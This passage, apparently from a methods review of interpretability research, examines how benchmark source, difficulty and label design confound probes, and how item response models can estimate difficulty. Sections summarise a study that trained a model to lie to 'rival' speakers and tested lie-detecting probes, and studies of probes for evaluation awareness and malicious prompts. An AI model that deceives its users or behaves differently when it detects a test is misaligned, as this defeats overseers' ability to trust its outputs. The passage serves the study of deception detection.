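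Sahoo and colleagues' steering experiment was too small to support their claim that the geometry has no functional role. With 15 items, the difference between 40.0% and 31.7% is little more than one item. With 20 random directions, the result could reach the usual 5% threshold only if the chosen direction beat all of them. The chosen direction was also a difference between benchmarks, so it had the same confound as the probe. If steering had worked, it might have done so by changing the format of the answer rather than the reasoning.

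### Truth and the prescribed answer

Researchers sometimes train a truth probe on honest answers and then apply it to a model that lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the training labels alone can make the probe score below chance, so such a score isn't enough to conclude that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

The argument uses a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit and a speaker asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one.

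| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the ally trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are identical. A probe trained on these trials to predict the truth therefore receives the same labels as one trained to predict the prescribed answer, and the two end up with the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. A researcher might call the result a "truth probe" because truth was the intended target, but the training data equally supports calling it a "prescribed-answer probe".

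In the rival rows, the truth label and the prescribed-answer label are always opposite. If the probe ranks a proportion *a* of the pairs of rival trials correctly by truth, it ranks 1 − *a* correctly by prescribed answer, so its two AUROCs add up to 1. For example, a truth AUROC of 0.1 means a prescribed-answer AUROC of 0.9. With these AUROCs, the probe still carries information about the bit, and reversing its scores would make it a good truth probe on rival trials.

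Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for playing the game until it lied on every rival trial tested. A truth probe trained on final-layer activations from ally trials then had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 in all three runs, so the model's activations still contained the truth in a form that a linear probe could read.

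The second probe also had about twice as much training data, roughly 700 trials compared with 350. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal amounts, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. This matters less than it might seem, because the labels agree on every ally trial. More ally trials might have changed which label the probe's predictions happened to match on rival trials, but they could not have provided any information for distinguishing the labels. The main conclusion, that a linear probe can recover the bit, also needs only one successful probe.

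Perfect aliasing does not always produce a score below chance. Two other models learned to always give rivals the same answer, whatever the bit was. Probes trained on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on these models' rival trials, although the labels were ambiguous in the same way as before.

Jayabahu also applied two ally-trained probes to Llama-3.1-8B under a single prompt, one trained under that prompt and the other under a different one. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The usual held-out check did not reveal this difference because the held-out data, like the training data, contained only ally trials.

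The probe trained on both kinds of trial may have found a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything the model believes, because the prompt states the secret bit and the probe could read it perfectly by the fourth layer. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a similar probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, which makes simple copying less likely. But no model that Jayabahu tested lied reliably in that version of the game.

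The greatest practical obstacle to training on both kinds of trial is the need for labelled examples of deception. A team monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may have none.

### When the instruction stands in for the lie

The deception dataset from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* uses the same statement with paired instructions, so the statement's subject and its difficulty for people stay the same. But if the instruction determines the label, a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction.

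How far this matters depends on how obedient the model is. Let *h* be the rate at which it lies under the honest instruction and *d* the rate under the deceptive one. If each instruction accounts for half the responses, Jayabahu shows that "told to deceive" and "lied" agree on this share of them:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − h) + d]

A model that lies 2% of the time when told to be honest and 90% of the time when told to deceive gives an agreement of 0.94. A probe that detected only the instruction would then be 94% accurate as a lie detector. As models follow instructions more reliably, it becomes harder to learn about lying from such a dataset. If the model always follows the instruction, the agreement is 1, and lying is completely confounded with the instruction to lie.

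To check whether probes use the instruction, Jayabahu inserted responses that stated no value for the bit and so could not be lies. Probes could still predict which instruction the model had received. An alternative is to compare lies with truthful answers under the same deceptive instruction, but this requires a model that disobeys fairly often. Jayabahu withheld five wordings of the instruction in turn, and only two left at least 25 obedient and 25 disobedient responses to rivals. The AUROCs for those two were 0.607 and 0.080, too far apart to support any conclusion about lying.

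### Whole benchmarks as difficulty levels

Studies of difficulty itself can have the same flaw. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study how DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model in Bulut's within-problem test, responds to harder mathematics. Each difficulty level came from a different source, so difficulty and source changed together. The easy level was AMC23, a set of 40 American competition problems; the medium level was 60 problems from AIME, the next stage of the same competition; and the hard level was 503 problems from OlympiadBench.

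The levels may even be in the wrong order for this model. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured its pass rates on the same benchmarks. The model solved 67.3% of OlympiadBench problems, but only 52.3% of AIME problems from 2024 and 39.0% of those from 2025. On these figures, Cheng and colleagues' "hard" level was easier for the model than their "medium" one, although they used a subset of OlympiadBench that could be harder than the whole.

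The table below orders the benchmarks by the model's pass rate. The last three columns, from Cheng and colleagues, describe the model when it writes out its reasoning. The first two of these give the makeup of the tokens that activated its 20 most active features, and the third gives the share of the 100 strongest activations that came from one dominant feature.

| Benchmark | Assigned level | Pass rate | Number tokens | Word tokens | Dominant feature's share |
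|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 | Easy | 91.5% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 82% |
| OlympiadBench | Hard | 67.3% | 8.0% | 37.7% | 100% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Medium | 52.3% and 39.0% | 20.5% | 29.4% | 96% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that harder problems move the model from numerical processing towards conceptual abstraction. With the benchmarks in this order, there is no such trend, only a difference between OlympiadBench and the other two. AMC and AIME answers in these sets are whole numbers from 0 to 999, while OlympiadBench answers have no such restriction. This alone might explain why fewer numbers appear among OlympiadBench's most activating tokens.

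The dominant feature's share could also rise from 82% to 100% because the levels contain different numbers of problems, with no change in how the model reasons. The counts are 40, 60 and 503, and the share rises in the same order. The 100 strongest activations in a large pool are more extreme than those in a small one, so they tend to come from whichever feature has the highest peaks.

The study's finding of stability is more robust. The dominant feature's activation stayed between 72.8 and 75.2 on all three levels. This could hide an effect of difficulty only if a difference between the sources cancelled it out.

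Cheng and colleagues also compare the model when it writes out its reasoning with the same model when it answers directly. They trained a separate autoencoder for each mode, on 108 million tokens for one and 65 million for the other, with different batch sizes, so the autoencoder is confounded with the mode. They report that average activation among the top features was about 9.0 with written reasoning and 11.7 without it. This difference could come from the model or from the autoencoders, and no analysis of the two sets of features can determine which.

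*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) avoids both problems. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answers and training rewards the correct ones. The study had the model attempt each training problem eight times and sorted the problems into easy, medium and hard by how often it succeeded, so all three levels came from the same pool. It then trained a copy of the model on each level and analysed every copy with the same fixed autoencoder. Training on hard problems strengthened 35 reasoning-related features that training on the other two levels did not. The corresponding counts were 5 for easy problems and 4 for medium ones.

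Drawing every level from one pool removes differences between benchmarks, but the levels can still differ in subject. Training on hard problems strengthened some features that respond to the letters naming points in geometry, perhaps because the hard level contained more geometry. If so, the researchers would also have to balance the levels by topic before they could attribute the 35 features to difficulty.

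### Crossing label, source and difficulty

Researchers can prevent perfect confounding by collecting items so that every label occurs with every source and every level of difficulty. Adding more sources is not enough if each source still has only one label. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets to train probes that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to bypass a model's safety training. Merging two similar datasets left 17, of which six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A classifier using autoencoder features identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, and for 11 of the 17 datasets, knowing the dataset was enough to know the label.

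With several sources per label, Fomin could at least remove one dataset at a time from training and score the probe on the missing one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC over all the datasets was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 under this test. Between 28% and 44% of the most important autoencoder features were shortcuts, whose weight in the classifier depended on which datasets were in the training data. Sahoo and colleagues could not have run this test, because removing any of their benchmarks would have removed every example of one reasoning type.

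A probe can learn patterns specific to a source even when that source contains both labels. Fomin found an average accuracy gap of 12.5 percentage points between the two tests on five such datasets. A probe can learn how malicious prompts differ from harmless ones in one collection, but the difference can take another form in other collections.

Crossing one nuisance attribute with the label can leave another tied to it, as Devbunova's study of evaluation awareness shows. Studies usually compare benchmark questions with casual requests from real users, so layout and label coincide. A probe trained on this comparison classified 94.5% of user requests as evaluations after a language model had rewritten them in benchmark layout. Devbunova then added the two missing combinations to the training data: the rewritten requests and some conversational text from a benchmark. The new probe misclassified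 only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and correctly classified all of the conversational benchmark text as evaluations.

Devbunova concludes that the new probe learned the underlying concept of being evaluated, but it could have learned to recognise ShareGPT's subject matter, because every deployment prompt, rewritten or not, began as a ShareGPT request and every evaluation prompt came from elsewhere. The perfect score on conversational benchmark text makes this more likely, if anything. Each of those prompts was just the opening turn of a dialogue, which would rarely contain any sign of a test but might well have a recognisable style. These prompts were also shorter than the others.

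Pairing keeps the source from determining the label, because both versions of each item are written from the same task. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt is framed as a user's request for help and the other as a test. The two match in topic, style and length, but differ in the wording that conveys the framing, such as an explicit mention of a benchmark. A probe could learn those words, so the pairs would need to signal a test in several unrelated ways, with some held out to test the probe.

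The grid below compares three ways of collecting 800 items from two sources. A dash marks an empty cell.

| Design | Label | Source A, easy | Source A, hard | Source B, easy | Source B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | Phenomenon | – | – | 100 | 300 |
| Tied | Control | 300 | 100 | – | – |
| Balanced but not crossed | Phenomenon | 200 | – | – | 200 |
| Balanced but not crossed | Control | – | 200 | 200 | – |
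| Crossed | Phenomenon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Crossed | Control | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the tied design, no column contains both labels, so no comparison of items with and without the phenomenon can hold source and difficulty fixed. The balanced design would pass most routine checks. Half of each label's items come from source A and half are hard, so neither source nor difficulty alone predicts the label. But the two together predict it perfectly, because easy items from A and hard items from B always have the phenomenon. A model's activations might well contain a direction for "hard problem from source B", and a probe could use it.

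Only the crossed design allows the comparison in all four columns. If a probe separates the labels in all four, neither source nor these two levels of difficulty can explain its success. If it succeeds in only one column, the researcher can look for a shortcut there. The design also lets researchers train a probe on source A and evaluate it on source B, as in Fomin's test, with every label present in both sources.

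Crossing makes each comparison less precise. With 100 items per cell, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard error of about 0.04 within a column, and averaging the four columns reduces this to about 0.02. Each further attribute with two values doubles the number of cells, so it makes sense to cross the attributes most likely to mislead the probe and, where some cells end up smaller than others, to adjust for the remaining imbalance by regression. An uncrossed attribute can have a large effect. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length, and found that when they pooled the groups, differences between groups within a task typically accounted for most of a probe's coefficient.

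Some attributes are easy to cross because the researcher controls them. Jayabahu randomised which letter stood for 0 and which for 1 on every trial, so the letter the model had to write was almost uncorrelated with the answer it represented. Researchers can often randomise layout and instruction wording in the same way. For reasoning types, an author could write deductive, inductive and abductive questions about the same facts, with the same number of options.

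Researchers have less control over difficulty because they cannot assign it to items at random, and rewriting an item to fill an empty cell may change how hard it is. They therefore have to measure difficulty on the finished items and collect more candidates than they need so that enough land in each cell.

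## Choosing which difficulty to measure

A researcher who wants to balance a dataset by difficulty needs a score for every item. The score can come from people's ratings or exam results, from the answers of many language models, from the studied model's own pass rate, or from a rubric for what the item demands. These scores often disagree, and the choice among them determines which confounders a study can rule out.

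### General difficulty and the model's own deviation

A model's chance of success on an item has two parts, which are easiest to separate in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure):

log-odds of success = (θ − b) + δ

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty for models in general, so θ − b determines the expected success rate. δ is the deviation specific to this model and this item. If θ = b, the expected success rate is 50%, which is log-odds of 0. If the model succeeds in 45 of 50 attempts, its log-odds are about 2.2, so δ is about +2.2.

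Suppose a phenomenon set contains medical questions and its control set contains geography questions, and a researcher has matched them so that θ = b for every item. The model is weak in medicine (δ = −1) and strong in geography (δ = +1), so it will answer 27% of the medical questions and 73% of the geography questions correctly. A feature that tracks the model's own chance of success will separate the two sets, although they are equally hard for models in general, because δ is still a confounder after controlling for b.

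A question's difficulty for one model can differ greatly from its difficulty for models in general. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang et al., 2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. One task asks whether a person in a chain of liars and truth-tellers is telling the truth. A model called BgGPT got all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong, presumably because it favoured "Yes" throughout. Another model, Hebrew-Gemma, did exactly the reverse. For BgGPT, "the answer is Yes" and "the model gets this right" are perfectly confounded. Matching the "Yes" and "No" questions on general difficulty would not help, because opposite biases can cancel out across models.

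Less extreme deviations seem to be common. Two models in the same data differ by only 14 correct answers, yet on 2,158 questions exactly one of them is right. Some of that disagreement could be luck, since two models with the same chance of answering each item correctly would still sometimes differ. Luo and colleagues provide better evidence with a prediction test. They hid about a tenth of the answers of 100 models and first predicted them with a statistical model that already let each language model's performance vary by task and by correct answer. Adding a further model–item interaction lowered the average prediction loss from 0.354 to 0.332 and reduced it in all ten repetitions.

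*ReasonBENCH* (2025) splits the variation in benchmark results by source and lists system–item interactions among the largest sources. In the comparison between models, differences between whole reruns of a benchmark explained only 0.6% of the variance, but 26.7% remained unexplained. Some of that is probably luck on single items rather than stable deviation.

Controlling for the studied model's own pass rate removes both θ − b and δ, because the log-odds of the pass rate are their sum. But the phenomenon may itself change the pass rate. Suppose the phenomenon is following a misleading hint, which halves the model's pass rate. On a question the model would normally answer correctly 80% of the time, the rate drops to 40%. Matching on the observed rate then pairs this question with a harder control question, one the model answers correctly 40% of the time without a hint. The matching has created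 a difference in difficulty, so a feature that tracks difficulty will separate the two sets. In other cases, the matching can remove part of the effect the researcher wanted to study.

A researcher can avoid this by measuring the pass rate in a neutral condition, which here means asking the same questions without the hint. This method works only if the phenomenon can be switched off, which is impossible when it arises from the question itself.

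### What each measure costs and misses

Human response data are easy to obtain only when an exam board or competition has published them. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used medical licensing questions, each answered by more than 300 medical students. Few interpretability teams could collect that many responses for new items. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) collected the success rates that American mathematics competitions publish for each problem, and several probing studies use the resulting dataset, E2H-AMC. The dataset mixes contests with different entrants. AIME contestants have already done well in an earlier round, so a problem that 30% of them solve is harder than one that 30% of first-round contestants solve. A difficulty scale that does not correct for this will rank some problems in the wrong order.

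Expert ratings are a cheaper substitute. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reports that expert labels of easy, medium and hard followed American pupils' success rates on national mathematics questions. Asking a language model to rate difficulty works much less well. GPT-4o's estimates correlated at only 0.01 to 0.15 with the pupils' results, and the 21 models that Li and colleagues tested had an average correlation of 0.28 across four exams.

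Each model's ratings were also poor predictors of its own errors, with an average AUROC of 0.56. Li and colleagues interpret this as a lack of introspection. But they showed each model the correct answer before asking for a rating, which may have made it harder for the model to judge whether it would have found that answer itself.

Estimating difficulty from many models takes little work for popular benchmarks, because leaderboards publish answers item by item. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted an item response model to the answers of more than 4,300 language models on each of six benchmarks. They then tested newer models from outside that pool and found that accuracy fell consistently from the easiest tenth of items to the hardest, so the difficulty scores carry over to new models on average. By construction, the scores do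 not capture δ, and they cannot rank items that almost every model solves. New items also have no published leaderboard answers, so the researcher must run many models on them.

Measuring difficulty by a model's own pass rate requires only one model, but many attempts per problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues made 50 attempts per problem with small models but only 5 with the larger GPT-OSS-20B, because of the expense. At a true pass rate of 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 attempts and 22 with 5. A model that succeeds in all 5 attempts could still have a true pass rate of 60%.

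The pass rate is a strong control, since Bulut could predict outcomes well from other attempts at the same problem. But it needs a reliable answer key, and it measures difficulty for only one model under one setting. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) similarly argues that weaknesses found by methods that explain a single model's difficulties are unlikely to transfer to other models.

A rubric can score an item without any person or model having to answer it, so the score does not change as models improve. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 rubrics that grade an item from 0 to 5 or above on demands such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. A language model applied all 18 to 16,108 items.

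The rubrics can also separate sources of difficulty that a single score merges. An exercise with ten simple additions is harder to get entirely right than one with a single addition, but it demands no more quantitative reasoning. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore score "volume" separately, along with how unusual an item is and how hard it is to guess. Predictors that used these scores forecast a model's success on unfamiliar benchmarks better than predictors based on the text alone.

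A rubric misses whatever its writers did not think of. None of the 18 rubrics would capture BgGPT's preference for "Yes", for example. Researchers must also fit the scores to a given model's results before they can tell how hard an item is for that model. Errors by the annotating model carry over into every later analysis.

### How far people and models agree

Kordi and colleagues compared their model-based difficulty scores with school grade, question and answer length, number of reasoning steps, and expert ratings. Most correlations were weak. The highest were 0.56 for answer length on MATH, a competition benchmark, and 0.49 for number of reasoning steps on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Neither correlation held across benchmarks. The number of steps correlated with difficulty at −0.08 on MATH, and answer length did so at −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark.

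They conclude that language models and people find different tasks hard. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because most of these measures don't record how hard people found the questions. For example, a question may be easy for the 14-year-olds it was written for, or easy for everyone despite being long.

Li and colleagues provide a better test because their human scores come from real exams. They estimated difficulty for models from the answers of 21 language models and compared the resulting ranking with the human one.

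| Exam | Rank correlation between human and model difficulty | Items that at least 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 76% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 36% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 46% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 55% |

Saturation partly explains the low figure for the medical exam. When every respondent answers every item, the item response model they used, the Rasch model, bases an item's difficulty only on how many respondents get it right. Three quarters of the medical questions were each solved by at least 90% of the 21 models, which means by 19, 20 or 21 of them. These questions therefore share only three difficulty values, and a ranking with so many ties could not closely match the students' ranking. Saturation cannot be the whole explanation, because the English exam had far fewer saturated items than SAT mathematics but a lower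 correlation.

Human difficulty is therefore a poor stand-in for model difficulty on these exams.

### What activations encode

Early results seemed to suggest that a model's activations contain only one kind of difficulty, in which case a researcher could control for that kind and ignore the others. Lugoloobi and Russell trained probes on 500 problems from each of several datasets. The best probes reached correlations of 0.88 with human difficulty on E2H-AMC and 0.81 with human difficulty on programming problems, but only 0.58 with difficulty on GSM8K, where the labels came from language models. Larger models gave clearly better probes for the human labels but only slightly better ones for the model-based labels.

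They inferred that models represent human difficulty better than difficulty for other models. However, the two types of label came from different datasets. GSM8K contains school word problems, which probably vary less in difficulty than competition problems, and a narrower range usually lowers a correlation.

Lugoloobi and colleagues removed this confound by probing for both kinds of difficulty on the same E2H-AMC problems, again before the model began its answer. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and true difficulty for the probe and for a baseline that used only the words of the problem.

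| Model | Human difficulty: probe | Human difficulty: words only | Own pass rate: probe | Own pass rate: words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

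Human difficulty is again easier to predict than the model's own pass rate. For the Qwen models, noise in the pass rates can explain little of this gap, because those rates come from 50 attempts. But human difficulty is also much easier to predict from the words alone. The probe improves on prediction from the words by 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 for the model's own pass rate. These improvements are not strictly comparable, because gains are harder to achieve near the top of the scale. Still, they are no evidence that activations add more about human difficulty than about the model's own.

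For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's correlation with the pass rate falls from 0.58 to 0.40 as reasoning effort rises. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the success signal becomes less accessible in the activations. The words-only baseline suggests a simpler explanation. Its correlation falls by almost the same amount, from 0.42 to 0.25, although the words of the problems do not change with effort, so its fall must come from the pass rates. Each pass rate is based on only five attempts, and at high effort more problems presumably have a perfect score, which leaves less variation to predict.

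The two kinds of difficulty are still distinct. At every effort level, a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own successes predicted its failures better than the human difficulty scores did. The length of the model's reasoning rose with human difficulty even on problems the model could solve reliably, so response length is a risky substitute for the model's own difficulty. On programming problems, probes for success reached AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.91 for two small coding models and 0.67 to 0.71 for GPT-OSS-20B. The words of the problem alone gave an AUROC of 0.86 for the smaller coding model, which means that much of that signal was also in the problem text.

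Model-based difficulty can also be decoded on tasks left out of training, which is a more demanding test. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* reports that, for a 27-billion-parameter model, probes predicted the difficulty of planning problems from such tasks with a squared error of 2.72, compared with 4.00 for a baseline given only the task. After the researchers removed everything in the activations that simple properties of the problem could predict, the error rose to 3.60. Most of the improvement over the baseline therefore came from information that those simple properties also carry.

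#### Changes during reinforcement learning

Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked both kinds of difficulty while they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning on MATH problems. The model's accuracy on test problems rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. The probe for human difficulty on E2H-AMC held steady or improved, while the probe for model-based difficulty on GSM8K lost up to half its performance in the early and middle layers. When they controlled for training step, they found that more accurate checkpoints tended to have a better human-difficulty probe and a slightly worse model-difficulty probe.

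They interpret this as reinforcement learning strengthening a stable human signal and overwriting a noisy one. Differences between the datasets could also explain the result. MATH consists of competition problems and, as Ding and colleagues note, overlaps slightly with E2H-AMC, so training may have improved how the model represents that kind of problem. The GSM8K labels also stayed fixed throughout training. They record how hard the problems were for a pool of older models, so a weaker probe does not show that the trained model represents its own difficulties less well. The study followed only one training run of this model in this way. Measuring each checkpoint's pass rate on E2H-AMC would be a better test, because the human and model difficulty labels would then cover the same problems.

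#### Transfer across languages

In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) translated E2H-AMC into 20 more languages and trained difficulty probes on four models. The probes' correlations averaged 0.80 to 0.85 in the language they were trained on and 0.76 to 0.78 in the others. This seems to conflict with *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, which found much weaker agreement between languages about which school problems are hard for models.

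The choice of labels explains the apparent conflict. Civelli and colleagues describe their target as difficulty "according to the model itself", but they used the human scores and gave every translation of a problem the same score. Their result therefore shows that a model represents human difficulty similarly across languages, but it cannot show whether the same problems are hard for the model in Swahili and in English. Translations also share numbers and formulas, which may help a probe transfer between languages.

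The choice of layer matters more than the choice of language. When Civelli and colleagues probed the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, probes worked best within a language at about layer 30 and across languages at about layer 16. Using the later layer across languages lowered the correlation by 0.18, while using the earlier layer within a language lowered it by only 0.01. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* places difficulty mainly in specific attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in the final layer. However, it compared each head with a direction learned from the final layer, which would favour heads close to that layer. Civelli and colleagues trained a new probe at every layer, so their result is better evidence of where the information is available.

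A successful steering experiment does not rule out a difficulty confounder, because steering along a difficulty direction can also change what a model does. When Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards "easy", its accuracy rose on problems of every predicted difficulty and its answers became shorter. A supposed "reasoning" direction might improve accuracy because it overlaps with difficulty.

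### Matching the measure to the claim

Activations carry information about both how difficult an item is for humans and how difficult it is for the model, so which one to control for should depend on what the researcher wants to claim.

| Claim | Difficulty measure to use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A property of the items, not their general difficulty, explains a result found across many models | Difficulty estimated from many models | Leaves each model's deviations uncontrolled |
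| A probe detects a state of the studied model, such as lying | Own pass rate in a neutral condition | Needs many attempts and a phenomenon that can be switched off |
| A probe predicts whether a particular attempt will succeed | Own pass rate under the same settings, or comparison within items | Uninformative on items that the model always or never solves |
| A feature responds to one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning | Rubric scores for the other demands | Misses demands that no rubric describes |
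| A model represents how hard people find a problem | Human response data as the target, own pass rate as the control | Human data are scarce outside exams and competitions |

When the phenomenon affects whether the model succeeds on an item and the researcher cannot switch it off, difficulty estimated from many models is the safer control, provided the phenomenon does not affect those models in the same way. The researcher can then claim only that general difficulty does not explain the result, which could still come from the studied model's particular strengths and weaknesses.

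Using two controls can help locate the problem. If an effect survives a control for general difficulty but disappears after a control for the neutral pass rate, the most likely explanation is the model's own deviations from general difficulty. If the researcher instead measured the pass rate with the phenomenon present, the same pattern is ambiguous, because the control may have removed the phenomenon along with the confounder.

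## Fitting an item response model to language models' answers

The share of models that solve an item is the simplest measure of its general difficulty, and it works well when every model answers every item. But some answers are often missing. In the repository behind *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, for example, some datasets have answers from far fewer models than others. The share then depends partly on which models answered. An item response model accounts for this by estimating every model's ability θ and every item's difficulty b together.

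The evidence on how to fit an item response model to language models' answers comes from research on benchmarks. Applying it to interpretability datasets is an extrapolation, though most of the same statistical problems should arise there.

### Choosing the respondents

The precision of a difficulty estimate depends mainly on how many different models answered the item. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) simulated pools of 25 to 1,000 respondents and found that the error in the item estimates shrank with the square root of the pool's size, so halving the error takes four times as many models. If abilities have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error for an item of average difficulty is at least about 0.22 with 100 independent models and 0.11 with 400.

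In the simulations of *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), adding items improved the estimates of the models' abilities but did little for the estimates of the items. An interpretability team therefore can't make up for a small pool of models by writing more items.

The pool also needs both weak and strong models, because if every model solves an item, we learn only that the item is easy. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) added four weaker models to its eight strong ones for this reason.

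Related models tend to solve the same items, so a second fine-tuned copy of a model adds little information, but the usual standard errors are calculated as if it were an independent respondent. Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 leaderboard models to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* The pool contained only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of model family and size.

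Paquin and Jain consider this redundancy harmless for the item estimates, and the difficulties they estimated from two random halves of the pool correlated at 0.992. But a random split puts models from the same family in both halves, which must account for some of the agreement. Keeping each family in a single half would better test whether the difficulties hold for unrelated models.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, removed near-duplicate models before fitting, choosing 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. Other studies can easily use this method, although weaker similarities among related models will remain.

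The pool should exclude the model under study and its relatives. Suppose 30 of 100 respondents are versions of the studied model and always agree with it. Half of the other 70 models solve item A and half solve item B, but the studied model solves only A. The overall success rates are then 65% and 35%, which puts the items about 1.2 apart in log-odds, although they are equally hard for the other 70 models. The estimate of general difficulty now includes the studied model's own deviation δ, so a researcher who controls for that estimate can no longer separate δ from general difficulty.

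In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) excluded the six models they planned to test, along with related ones, from calibration. This and other criteria left 102 models for calibration. The researchers then held the item estimates fixed and estimated each test model's θ from its own answers. An interpretability team could do the same for the model it probes.

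### Filling the response matrix

The response matrix has a row for each respondent and a column for each item, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the phenomenon can be switched off, the models should answer the items with it off. For a dataset of instructed lies, for example, the models would answer the underlying questions without being told to lie.

#### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts by one model give a better estimate of its success rate, but they don't create new respondents, as Takayama and Shimizu stress. Suppose 20 models each attempt every item 50 times. Entering the attempts as 1,000 separate respondents could make the standard errors of the item difficulties up to seven times too small, because the estimates still depend on which 20 models are in the pool. Each model's result on an item should instead be entered as a count, such as 35 successes in 50 attempts.

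The same caution applies to one model at two levels of reasoning effort. Each setting can have its own θ, but the researcher should group the answers from both when calculating standard errors.

#### Probabilities instead of right and wrong

For some language models, a researcher can see the probability assigned to each option of a multiple-choice item and enter the probability of the correct option, say 0.8, instead of a 1 or a 0. Takayama and Shimizu fit both kinds of response in a single item response model, assuming that the two have the same expected value for a given language model and item.

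In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, where that assumption held, adding 50 respondents with probabilities to 100 with right-or-wrong answers gave slightly smaller errors in the item estimates than adding 100 more with right-or-wrong answers. But adding a few respondents with right-or-wrong answers to 100 with probabilities made the estimates worse, because the method gave the noisier answers equal weight. The size of these effects depends on how much less the probabilities vary than the right-or-wrong answers, and they chose that difference rather than measuring it.

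The assumption that probabilities and right-or-wrong answers have equal expected values often fails. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 and the other three 0.2 each scores 0.4 on the probability scale, but it always scores 1 on the right-or-wrong scale if it picks its most probable option every time. Takayama and Shimizu had both kinds of data on MMLU for 22 models, from two leaderboards, and the right-or-wrong answers tended to produce higher ability estimates. Converting each set of probabilities into a single choice closed much of the gap in average scores.

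Probabilities are therefore most useful when they are available for every respondent under the same prompt. They are not useful for models that reason at length before answering, because an option's probability immediately after the question is not the probability that the model will choose it after reasoning. For those models, repeated attempts are a better source, as long as the researcher samples the answers instead of always taking the most probable token.

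#### Items that everyone solves or nobody solves

If every model solves an item, lowering b always improves the fit, so the estimate goes to minus infinity. It goes to plus infinity for an item that no model solves. Researchers usually drop both kinds of item. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items, 8% of their collection, on which all the generative models gave the same answer. The models were right on most of these items, a large share of which were safety items with an obvious answer.

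Some estimation methods avoid infinite values by pulling every estimate towards an average, but they can't supply the missing information. Hofmann and colleagues note that items none of their calibration models solved all receive effectively the same maximum difficulty, so the estimates miss differences among these items that a stronger model's answers would show.

In an interpretability dataset, dropping such items can upset the balance between labels. If the phenomenon set consists mostly of obvious safety questions and the control set of science questions, the phenomenon set will lose more items. Researchers should at least report how many items each label lost. They could also keep the items that every model solved as a separate group and compare phenomenon and control items within it, which doesn't require a value for b.

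### One, two or three parameters

The simplest response model gives the probability P that a model succeeds on an item as

P = σ(θ − b)

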